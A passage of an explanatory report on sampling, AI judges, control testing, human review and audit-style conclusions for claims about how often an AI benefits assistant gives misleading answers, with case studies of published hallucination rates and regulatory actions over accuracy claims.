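For some benefits questions, a program can produce the key by calculating a tenant's deadline from her moving date, or her likely award from her earnings. The judge then only has to compare the key with the assistant's answer. Unusual questions need a key written by hand, which may contain mistakes. Even with a good key, many of the judge's flags may be false alarms when errors are rare. If the judge wrongly rejected 2.3% of sound answers, as Claude did with the key, nearly half of its flags on the October answers would be false alarms.

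### Judges that look things up or abstain

A judge without an answer key can look for evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that work through explicit checking steps instead of judging only the text they receive. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a guarantee about how often such a judge is wrong.

Their judge first gives a verdict from memory. The researchers measure its uncertainty by how evenly it divides its probability between "true" and "false". If the uncertainty is below a set threshold, they accept the verdict. If not, the judge reads three web search results and gives a new verdict, which they check against a second threshold. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

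The researchers set both thresholds on answers with known labels so that the upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. They tested four small judges on answers from two models to four sets of factual questions, and the error rate stayed within the limit in every combination. When they repeated two of the searches about three months later, many of the web pages had changed, but the thresholds still worked.

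Searching greatly increased the number of answers the judge could handle. With a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, it raised the share of answers one judge accepted from 7% to 82% on a set of real search queries. With a 5% limit, the judges accepted between 3% and 21% of answers on the easiest set and almost none on the two hardest. Larger judges would probably accept more. The "known" labels came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference, so that model's mistakes affect the measured error rates.

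The guarantee is useful for questions that systems often get wrong. It has little value for Claim 2 because it limits the error rate across all accepted verdicts together. If 2.5% of the October answers are misleading, a judge that confidently passed every answer would be wrong only 2.5% of the time, which is within a 5% limit, but it would catch none of the misleading answers. The practitioner therefore still needs to know the detection rate.

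Abstentions show the practitioner which answers people should grade first. The practitioner can treat them as a separate stratum and sample it heavily. Leaving them out of the estimate, like leaving out unresolved answers, would probably make the assistant look better than it is.

### Estimating error rates with no trusted labels

Under certain assumptions, a practitioner can estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for medical tests. The method requires two tests and two groups of people with different rates of disease. For the benefits assistant, the tests could be two judge models, and the groups could be answers about deadlines and all other answers.

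There are six unknowns: a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each judge, and the true rate of misleading answers in each group. In a group with true rate r, the judges' verdicts give three equations:

both flag = r × D₁D₂ + (1 − r) × F₁F₂

only judge 1 flags = r × D₁(1 − D₂) + (1 − r) × F₁(1 − F₂)

only judge 2 flags = r × (1 − D₁)D₂ + (1 − r) × (1 − F₁)F₂

The four shares must total 100%, so the share that neither judge flags follows from the other three. Each group therefore gives three equations, and two groups give six equations for the six unknowns. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in which outputs are called misleading and which are called sound. The practitioner picks the solution in which the judges do better than chance.

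Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated infection rates of 2.7% and 71.7%, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, so the method worked well in this case.

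The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates in both groups. Claude's uneven record on the solar-cell answers makes this doubtful. The method also assumes that the judges err independently, so that when one judge misses a misleading answer, the other is no more or less likely to miss it. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two language models are more like two X-rays. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

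Suppose 15% of deadline answers and 5% of the others are misleading. With 20,000 deadline answers out of 200,000, the overall rate is 6%, and Claim 2 is false. Suppose also that 40% of the misleading answers in each group are so plausible that both judges treat them exactly like sound ones. Each judge independently catches 90% of the remaining misleading answers and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The practitioner would see these verdicts:

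| Group | Both flag | Only judge 1 | Only judge 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline answers | 7.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 82.2% |
| Other answers | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 87.6% |

Solving the equations gives error rates of 9% and 3%, or 3.6% overall, so Claim 2 appears to be true. But the solution counts the plausible errors as sound answers, so it puts each judge's detection rate at 90%, when each actually flags only 56% of misleading answers.

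The verdicts would not reveal the mistake, because six equations with six unknowns leave no spare data for checking the fit. A third judge would give 14 equations for eight unknowns, which can expose some shared errors. But if the third judge also accepted the plausible errors, the same false solution would fit perfectly. Shared false alarms can bias the estimate in the other direction, because the method tends to count agreement between judges as evidence of a real error.

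A few human labels would expose the problem. If the solution were right, only about one in 1,000 of the deadline answers that neither judge flagged would be misleading, but reviewers who graded 100 of them would find about seven.

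## Relying on controls and keeping the evidence current

Every method so far depends on people labelling answers, which is slow and expensive. Auditors often check fewer invoices by relying on controls, the steps in a company's process that are meant to prevent or catch errors. Suppose a second employee has to approve each invoice before the bookkeeper enters it. If the auditor tests this step and finds that it works, fewer entries are likely to be wrong, so a smaller sample is enough. A practitioner could likewise label fewer of the benefits assistant's answers, but only with evidence that its controls affect how often answers mislead.

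### The audit risk model

Auditors describe the trade-off with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk of passing a false claim. Inherent risk is the chance that the error rate would exceed the tolerable rate without controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to bring the error rate back within that limit. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's own sample doesn't reveal the problem.

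A cautious practitioner sets inherent risk at 100%. With no evidence about the controls, control risk is also 100%, so an audit risk of 5% requires a detection risk of 5% and the familiar 299 clean answers for a 1% rate. If the practitioner can justify a 50% chance that the controls keep errors within tolerance, detection risk may rise to 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. The sample then has to satisfy:

n ≥ ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.99) = 229.1, so 230 answers

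| Chance that controls keep errors within tolerance | Detection risk allowed | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 299 |
| 20% | 6.25% | 276 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 80% | 25% | 138 |
| 95% | 100% | 0 |

The last row shows the formula's limits. Auditing standards don't let financial auditors rely on controls alone for anything material, and an assurer of AI answers has even less reason to do so.

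The 50% is the chance that the controls bring the rate of material errors below 1%, not the share of errors they catch. Controls that reliably stop half of all material errors would cut a rate of 3% to 1.5%, and Claim 1 would still be false.

The 5% is also easy to misread as the share of passes that are wrong. Suppose practitioners examine 1,000 assistants, half with a material error rate of exactly 1% and half with a rate of 0.4%. With samples of 230, about 50 of the bad assistants would produce a clean sample and pass, which is 5% of the total, as intended. But only about 200 of the good ones would pass, so about one pass in five would be wrong. With samples of 299, it would be about one in seven.

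### Testing the controls

The benefits operator might use six controls. Each can fail in its own way, so each needs its own test.

| Control | A test with known errors | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted scope: the assistant declines questions about appeals | Ask about appeals in 50 different ways and count the answers | Wrong answers to questions within scope |
| Approved sources: it uses only the operator's file of benefit rules | Change a savings limit in a test copy of the file and see whether the monthly check finds it | Rules that the file leaves out |
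| Citations: every statement links to a numbered passage | Attach some statements to the wrong passages | Omissions, and statements that go slightly beyond the passage |
| Output rules: a program blocks impossible amounts and dates | Submit drafts that offer £95 a week when the maximum is £90 | A wrong but possible amount, such as £45 |
| Human review: an adviser approves any answer that tells someone they don't qualify | Mix known errors in with the ordinary drafts | Errors that read well |
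| User corrections: claimants can report a mistake | Report known mistakes and time the repairs | Errors that claimants don't notice |

The practitioner first inspects the design, because a badly designed control can't work however carefully staff operate it. For example, an adviser who sees the draft but not the claimant's question can't tell what the draft leaves out. The practitioner then observes the control on an ordinary day. If the log shows one adviser approving 200 answers an hour, or one every 18 seconds, the review is probably a formality.

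Finally, the practitioner plants errors (seeding), counts how many get through, and removes those before they reach a claimant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI review systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. A practitioner who planted only false statements would therefore overrate AI review. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

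The planted errors also have to be as subtle as real ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant. The stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors in some tests, while the weakest missed most errors, whether subtle or blatant.

The time spent on checking also matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it could not consult the source, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A seeding test therefore has to run under everyday conditions, because advisers who know about the test may look up far more than usual.

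Controls that check small details can pass text that misleads as a whole. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers and found one wrong. The most common problem they found was overreach, in one or two sentences per paper. One abstract said that mislabelled data "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one. The system's automated auditor had passed these sentences.

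Combining controls helps most when they work differently. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), recalculating the numbers caught most of the 16 errors that people had found, and so did an AI auditor, but the two methods missed different errors. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI reviewers checked 72 student projects and reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation, so they complemented human reviewers.

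*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this kind of combination for the main US food benefit. In one version, staff reviewed only the cases an AI system had flagged, and in another they also did some ordinary review of the rest. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors with the first approach and 25 with the second. Even when it flagged all of them, the counts rose only to 21 and 27, because there were some types of error the AI could not detect.

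Claimants' corrections are probably the weakest of the six controls. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. But people may overstate how often they check, and those who find a mistake may not report it, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence of a low error rate.

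### How many errors human reviewers catch

Operators often rely most on human review. The FRC warns about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. In one of its examples, an audit firm reminds staff that its AI tool tends to "sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong".

The largest of the recent experiments supports the warning. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating the kinds of error that language models make. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognize, even though those rules were on the screen. Most of the serious errors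 in benefits advice are of this last kind.

Some obvious remedies did not work. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions. When participants had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But for a benefits operator, a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

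Professionals miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved either 8 or 2, with every answer already marked right or wrong. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair grade if they were told the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the 5 was too generous, the stated source made no significant difference. If benefits advisers behave the same way, they may be especially likely to approve an AI's answer that wrongly turns someone away.

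Other results are more encouraging. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after the researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. If a planted score were paired with a sound one, the experts' ratings would identify the planted one about 77% of the time. The planted scores were fairly conspicuous because they were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can check a note against what they heard the patient say, whereas an adviser checking a draft about rent support has to work out the answer.

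None of these figures shows how often benefits advisers would catch errors. In the emissions experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, while an adviser might read a hundred sound answers before a materially misleading one, and could easily stop looking for errors. The practitioner therefore has to measure how often the operator's own reviewers catch planted errors that are rare enough to resemble ordinary work.

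### Whether a new system earns the 50%

A practitioner who knows nothing about the controls has to put control risk at 100%. Any lower figure needs evidence, even 50%, which may sound like an admission of ignorance.

A track record is one source of evidence that the controls work. If they had only a 50% chance of keeping each version within tolerance, five versions in a row would succeed only 0.5^5, or about 3%, of the time. Five consecutive successes would therefore be reasonable evidence that the chance is at least 50%, provided that the versions and their uses were similar and a full sample confirmed each success. A new system has no such record. Five good months from one version don't count as five successes, because they mostly repeat the same result.

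The practitioner could instead combine a seeding test with the error rate before review. Suppose an adviser reviews every draft in a small trial, 2% of the drafts are materially misleading, and advisers stop 40 of 60 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 67%, with a lower bound of about 55%. At the lower bound, advisers would miss 45% of the misleading drafts, so 0.9% of answers (2% × 45%) would still be materially misleading, just within the limit in Claim 1. But the practitioner has to estimate the 2% by grading drafts, and a precise estimate would take a larger sample than the one they hoped to avoid.

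The 50% is hard to justify for a new system, so the practitioner should use the full sample. The smaller sample would also have saved little time. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on an answer, grading 69 fewer answers saves 23 hours, and designing and running tests of six controls could easily take longer. Testing controls makes more sense for an operator that wants assurance every month, because the results remain useful until the controls change.

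### From certification to recertification

The FRC describes how an audit firm can manage an AI tool over its life. The firm certifies the tool for a particular use by evaluating its inputs and design, and by testing its outputs. The tests cover ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of other cases, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Before full certification, the firm may release the tool to a few teams. It then monitors performance and recertifies the tool after an important change, when problems appear, or after a set time.

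During a limited release, teams often run the full old procedure alongside the new one, so the firm can compare the two results for each case. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI note-writer for 7,545 notes. Physicians evaluated 356 of the notes for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. An assurer would want to know how they chose the 356, because busy doctors may skip the notes that take longest to check.

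The FRC allows good test results to justify lighter human review. It also allows a firm to tolerate more errors at certification if a person will review the output thoroughly. Tolerating more errors is risky if reviewers catch only a third of the ones that matter, so the firm should first measure what share its reviewers catch. The FRC also notes that central testing gives less confidence when users write their own prompts, as claimants always do.

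### Why a conclusion expires

The October sample supports a conclusion about how version 4.1 answered the people who used it that month. If the operator switches to a newer model on 3 November, the conclusion still holds for October but does not cover the answers claimants get after the switch.

A new instruction to keep answers short can also change the error rate, for example if the tool then leaves out the sentence about deadlines. A new source can introduce outdated rules or displace the passage that the search used to find. The operator may not know about every change, since the supplier may update the model without much notice. The FRC therefore recommends monitoring third-party updates and controlling whether and how those updates reach the tool.

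New users can raise the error rate above the limit even if the software stays the same. Suppose the assistant's material error rate is 3% on questions about pensions and 0.4% on everything else. If pensions make up 2% of questions, the overall rate is about 0.45%. If the department then prints the assistant's address on its letters to pensioners and the share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 1.2%. A change in the law can also make correct answers misleading. If the deadline for rent support falls from 30 days to 21, answers that still give 30 days become misleading as soon as the new deadline takes effect.

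Reviewers can detect some of this drift by continuously grading small random samples. For example, they might grade 50 answers a week and investigate if they find three or more material errors among the 200 answers in any four-week block.

| True rate of material errors | Chance of three or more in 200 answers |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 94% |

The samples would probably reveal a jump to 3% within a block or two but could miss a gradual rise from 0.4% to 1% for months. Even if the assistant stayed at 0.4%, there would be about a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve blocks. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger sample and a search for the cause. Anyone who wants to draw a formal conclusion each time they check the results needs a sequential test.

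Weekly samples from an unchanged version can be added together. Six weeks at 50 a week gives 300 answers, enough to support Claim 1 if the practitioner planned that total in advance and every answer is sound. But if the operator changes the system every two weeks, each version gets only 100 graded answers, and the upper bound is about 3% even if all of them are sound. To support Claim 1 for each version, the operator would have to have about 150 answers graded a week or change the system less often.

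### Process evidence for general-purpose systems

For a general-purpose chatbot, this work may become impossible. If the chatbot had 1,000 uses, confirming 299 clean answers for each would take one reviewer about 50,000 hours, and a new version might arrive first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. The paper argues that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, evidence about surrounding systems such as monitoring more slowly, and evidence about governance, such as who can stop a release, slowest. Its concern is catastrophic risk, but the same reasoning applies to misleading answers. On this view, an assurer can't keep up with the outputs and should examine how the company tests, releases and corrects its models.

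Process evidence lasts partly because it is so far removed from the answers, which weakens this argument. A company's safety committee may meet every month whether its chatbot's advice about medicines is getting better or worse. An answer can also mislead when every control works as designed. For example, the assistant may correctly cite a file that contains an old savings limit.

There is also little direct evidence that better processes produce better outputs. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a method for examining both and try it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance. They say they rely on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and do not try to establish a causal link between process and outcomes. They treat the two kinds of evidence as complementary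 but incomplete.

The FRC's guidance is mostly about process, but it suggests that output testing may matter more for AI tools than for some others, because firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data or internal logic. That seems right for general-purpose systems too. An assurer can usefully confirm that a company tested each new model on 2,000 logged conversations before release, but someone still has to grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers about children's medicines to estimate how often they mislead parents.

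## Reaching an opinion and judging someone else's

Suppose the practitioner has followed up the 15 unresolved answers in the October sample and found one materially misleading and 11 sound, leaving three unresolved. The sample of 500 now contains three materially misleading answers and 13 with minor errors. The practitioner has to turn these findings into a conclusion officials can rely on.

### From errors to a projected total

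Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a standard on audit sampling, auditors start by investigating the cause of every error in a sample. If errors share a cause, they may search the whole population for others like them. Suppose two of the three material errors were answers that left out the 30-day deadline for rent support, because the assistant's search had found the page on amounts but not the page on deadlines. A program can list every October answer about rent support that mentions no deadline. If it finds 900, the operator knows which claimants to warn.

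The practitioner still counts both errors in the sample. Setting the 900 answers aside as a known problem and calculating an error rate for the rest would understate that rate, because the practitioner would be dividing up the answers after seeing where the errors fell.

The operator might argue that the third error was a one-off because it happened on 9 October, while the search was down for 20 minutes. Auditors call an error that does not represent the rest of the population an anomaly. The FRC expects anomalies to be extremely rare, and auditors must do extra work to reach a high degree of certainty before they leave one out of the projection. The practitioner would have to grade every answer from those 20 minutes and show that the search worked for the rest of the month. Suppose the log shows shorter failures on four other days. The error then stays in the projection. An answer that went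 wrong only because of the model's random choice of words could never count as an anomaly, because the same thing could have happened to any other answer.

The practitioner then projects the errors to all 200,000 answers, with each sampled answer standing for 400. The three unresolved answers count as errors. Similarly, if financial auditors can't test an item, for example because the paperwork is lost, they treat it as a misstatement.

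| | Claim 1: materially misleading | Claim 2: misleading in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in the sample | 3 | 16 |
| Projected to the month | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| Projected with the unresolved answers | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Total at which the claim fails | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Upper bound if the unresolved answers are sound | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Upper bound if they are all misleading | 2.4% | 5.5% |

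Under the FRC's standard, a sample is an inadequate basis for a conclusion if the projected errors exceed the tolerable amount. Claim 1 fails this test, with 2,400 projected errors against a limit of 2,000. Claim 2 passes, but the standard also states that the risk grows as the projection approaches the limit. The upper bound of 5.5% quantifies that risk.

A company can correct its ledger when an auditor finds errors. The operator can't recall answers that claimants have already read, but it can correct its claim about how many are misleading. The same sample would be just enough to support "fewer than 3% materially misleading", after allowing for errors that reviewers miss. Officials might not want an assistant with a 3% rate, because on their own figures it would cost claimants about £3 an answer instead of £1.

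### The four conclusions

Under the IAASB's standard, the practitioner gives an unmodified conclusion if the evidence supports the claim. Otherwise, the type of conclusion depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the claim the problem affects. The examples here are invented and concern Claim 1.

| Conclusion | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the claim. | Reviewers settle all 1,200 sampled answers and find three material errors, an upper bound of 0.65%. |
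| Qualified | The claim holds "except for" a limited problem. | The operator has lost the log for 14 October. |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the problem is pervasive. | Reviewers find 20 material errors in 500 answers, so the rate is almost certainly above 2.5%. |
| Disclaimer | The practitioner can't get enough evidence, and the gap could be pervasive. | Reviewers can't settle one answer in five. |

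*ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the equivalent standard for financial audits, defines a problem as "pervasive" if it is not confined to specific parts of the accounts, if it is confined but could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures fundamental to users' understanding.

One missing day affects only about 3% of October's answers, but those roughly 6,500 answers could include more than 2,000 bad ones. Officials would therefore learn only about the other 30 days from a qualified conclusion. Doubt about whether reviewers recognise misleading answers is worse because it affects every label, so a practitioner should not present it as a limited exception.

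### Deciding the benefits case

The evidence does not support Claim 1. Even if the last three answers were settled as sound, three material errors in 500 would still give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate. If the true rate is 0.6%, the practitioner would need a new sample of about 11,000 answers, all of them settled, for an 80% chance of bringing the upper bound below the 0.8% working threshold. But the evidence does not show that the claim is false either, so an adverse conclusion would also be wrong. If the operator won't pay for the larger sample, the practitioner should disclaim a conclusion on Claim 1.

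The evidence supports Claim 2 only if the reviewers' labels are right. If the reviewers missed no misleading answers and the three unresolved answers are sound, the upper bound from their sample is 4.8%. The judge model's test on 10,000 other answers gave a similar figure, 4.6%. These results do not independently confirm each other, because the practitioner calibrated the judge on reviewers' labels. If reviewers miss 30% of misleading answers, neither result supports the claim. The first result also doesn't support it if even one of the three unresolved answers is misleading.

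The practitioner therefore has to check the labels. A panel of benefits lawyers who haven't seen them could regrade both the sample and the calibration set. Suppose the panel finds no missed errors and settles the last three answers as sound. The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, and the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), a set of examples by its staff, has wording that the practitioner could adapt:

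> **Reasonable assurance.** Claim 2 is that fewer than 5% of the answers version 4.1 gave to the public on the operator's website in October 2026 were misleading in any way. In our opinion, this claim is fairly stated, in all material respects, under the operator's published definitions. We express no opinion on Claim 1, that fewer than 1% of those answers were materially misleading, because we could not obtain sufficient evidence. Three of the 500 answers we sampled were materially misleading, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5%.

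Without the panel's work, the practitioner could not give this opinion on Claim 2. If the parties had agreed on limited assurance from the start, the conclusion might be:

> **Limited assurance.** Two reviewers graded 500 randomly chosen answers. Nobody outside the team checked their labels, and three answers remain unresolved. This is less work than reasonable assurance requires, so our assurance is substantially lower. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Claim 2 is not fairly stated, in all material respects, under the operator's published definitions. We express no conclusion on Claim 1 because the unresolved answers could put the rate in our sample above 1%.

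The limited conclusion on Claim 2 is defensible because only 3.8% of the sample was misleading even with the unresolved answers included. But six more missed errors would bring that to 5%, so officials should read the description of the work before relying on the conclusion. The parties also have to choose the level of assurance in advance, because otherwise an operator that failed at the higher level could ask for the lower one.

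The practitioner remains responsible for some matters outside the sample. If the operator replaced version 4.1 before the practitioner signed the report, the practitioner can add a separate paragraph about the change, as long as it makes clear that the conclusion is not modified. The practitioner must also read any document that contains both the claims and the report. If the operator's brochure also includes the statement that "99% of our answers are correct", the practitioner must raise the inconsistency.

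### Checking a published error rate

Most published accuracy figures come without an assurance report, so readers have to judge the figures themselves. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a useful test case. Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares archived copies of the launch post. Early copies gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%. The published figure was 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and 4.2% again by the following evening. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra therefore appeared to hallucinate about a third as often as Sol in some copies and about a fifth as often in another.

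An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users get. It did not say which fix had changed the hallucination rate. Noise of a few percentage points matters much more for an error rate of 4% than for a test score of 60%.

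Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that late changes to scores are not unusual, because the model and the test settings are often still changing before a launch. He wants companies to report what they changed when they revise a score. Some of the other revisions to OpenAI's post raised the scores of models from its competitor Anthropic.

The table lists nine questions a reader can ask about any published error rate. The answers come from the launch post and the hallucination section of OpenAI's system card, on the assumption that both describe the same test.

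| Question | Astra's hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Population: which outputs does the rate cover? | New answers to old ChatGPT conversations, not ordinary use |
| Selection: who chose the items, and how? | Users of earlier models flagged them as containing errors |
| Number: how many items were there? | Not stated |
| Threshold: what counts as an error, and how many are too many? | Any factual error; no grading by consequence and no tolerable rate |
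| Reference record: what did graders accept as the truth? | Users' flags for repeated errors; not stated for other errors |
| Judge: how often did the grader miss errors or raise false alarms? | Not stated |
| Unresolved items: how many could nobody settle? | Not stated |
| Version: is this the system people use? | Astra at its best-scoring setting, which may differ from ChatGPT |
| Independence: who did the test? | OpenAI |

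Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised the system card, particularly for omitting the number of items. That number matters because an observed error rate of 4.2% would have an upper bound of about 6% with 500 items (21 errors), but about 4.7% with 5,000 items (210 errors). Even these bounds would apply only to similar flagged conversations, and only if the grading was right.

Without the missing answers, a reader can't use the 4.2% rate to predict how often Astra will mislead them, though the gaps don't show that the rate is wrong. OpenAI's record of changes was also uneven. The system card has a dated change log, which notes, for example, that OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on 22 September because of a misconfigured test. But Forlini had to reconstruct the changes to the launch post from archived copies.

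Even full answers to the nine questions would not reveal a fault in the testing software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such faults in their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two small models. One check altered the questions' format to see whether the scores changed. For two of the benchmarks, the scoring program never received the altered text, so the models would have seemed unaffected by formatting however sensitive they were. In another case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. The researchers also introduced a new fault while fixing an old one.

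Although this was one small case study, it gives readers a good reason to ask for a random sample of graded outputs along with the summary figures. Someone who looked at ten of the unreadable answers would probably have noticed the problem.

### When accuracy claims lack support

Regulators have acted against companies over accuracy claims, though the penalties have been mild. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI tools help hospitals write clinical documents (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Healthcare Dive reported that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, an identical threshold. Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and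 potentially deceptive to hospitals.

The formula for a clean sample requires about 300,000 graded documents with no critical errors to support a rate below 0.001%. At ten minutes each, grading them would take 50,000 hours.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to follow the law, and said elsewhere that this was not a financial settlement. The case therefore did not establish the true rate. The agreement should run for five years, until 2029, although the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

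Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC's April 2025 complaint against the company, independent testing found that the tool was right 53% of the time on general-purpose content, because Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only for academic writing. A tool could be 98% accurate on student essays and little better than a coin toss on blog posts, so the first thing to check about the figure was what kind of text it covered.

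The FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to approve a final order with Workado. MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025) dates the order to 28 August 2025. Workado may advertise how well its detector works only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it at the time. The FTC says the company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance for four years. The published terms include no payment for the past claims, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

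The order faces some political uncertainty. In July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), the first result came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. The FTC argued that it should not condemn a service merely because people could misuse it. That reasoning does not apply to Workado, because the complaint there concerned a false figure. The FTC's case page lists the final Workado order and shows no withdrawal. The agency has also continued to bring similar cases. In August 2026, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026).

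### Who could give an opinion now

People who aren't accountants can use the IAASB's assurance standard if they follow rules on quality control and ethics that are at least as demanding as the accountants' own, and name those rules in the report. An accounting firm or a specialist testing company could therefore do assurance work on the benefits assistant today if it had suitable criteria and reviewers who knew the benefit rules.

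Some organisations check outputs without offering assurance. *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment*, from the AI Assurance Lab at the University of Massachusetts medical school, describes assessments of clinical AI tools for learners, each based on 25 chosen scenarios. The company can correct facts about its system in the draft report but has no control over the ratings. The lab warns that its findings apply only to the version it tested and are not a certification or an assurance of future performance. This caution is justified because even if 25 answers were drawn at random and none were misleading, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of misleading answers would be about 11%.

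*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system for the companies that build the most capable models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they must trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, and some internal information | Achievable |
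| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's internals, test logs and decision records; staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The internals of all the company's models | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier model developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of its authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if companies adopt its recommendations.

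The levels concern claims about safety and security. They cover misleading content when it could harm someone, and the paper gives false medical information as an example, but an auditor could reach any of the four levels without estimating how often answers mislead. "Limited" also means something different here than in the IAASB's standard, because AAL-1 specifies a type of access to a frontier system as well as a level of confidence.

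Some of the AAL-2 methods would still help check an error rate. The auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company had described them correctly, and would check that the tested model was the one in public use. At Astra's launch, an auditor doing this could have asked why the hallucination rate had changed. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

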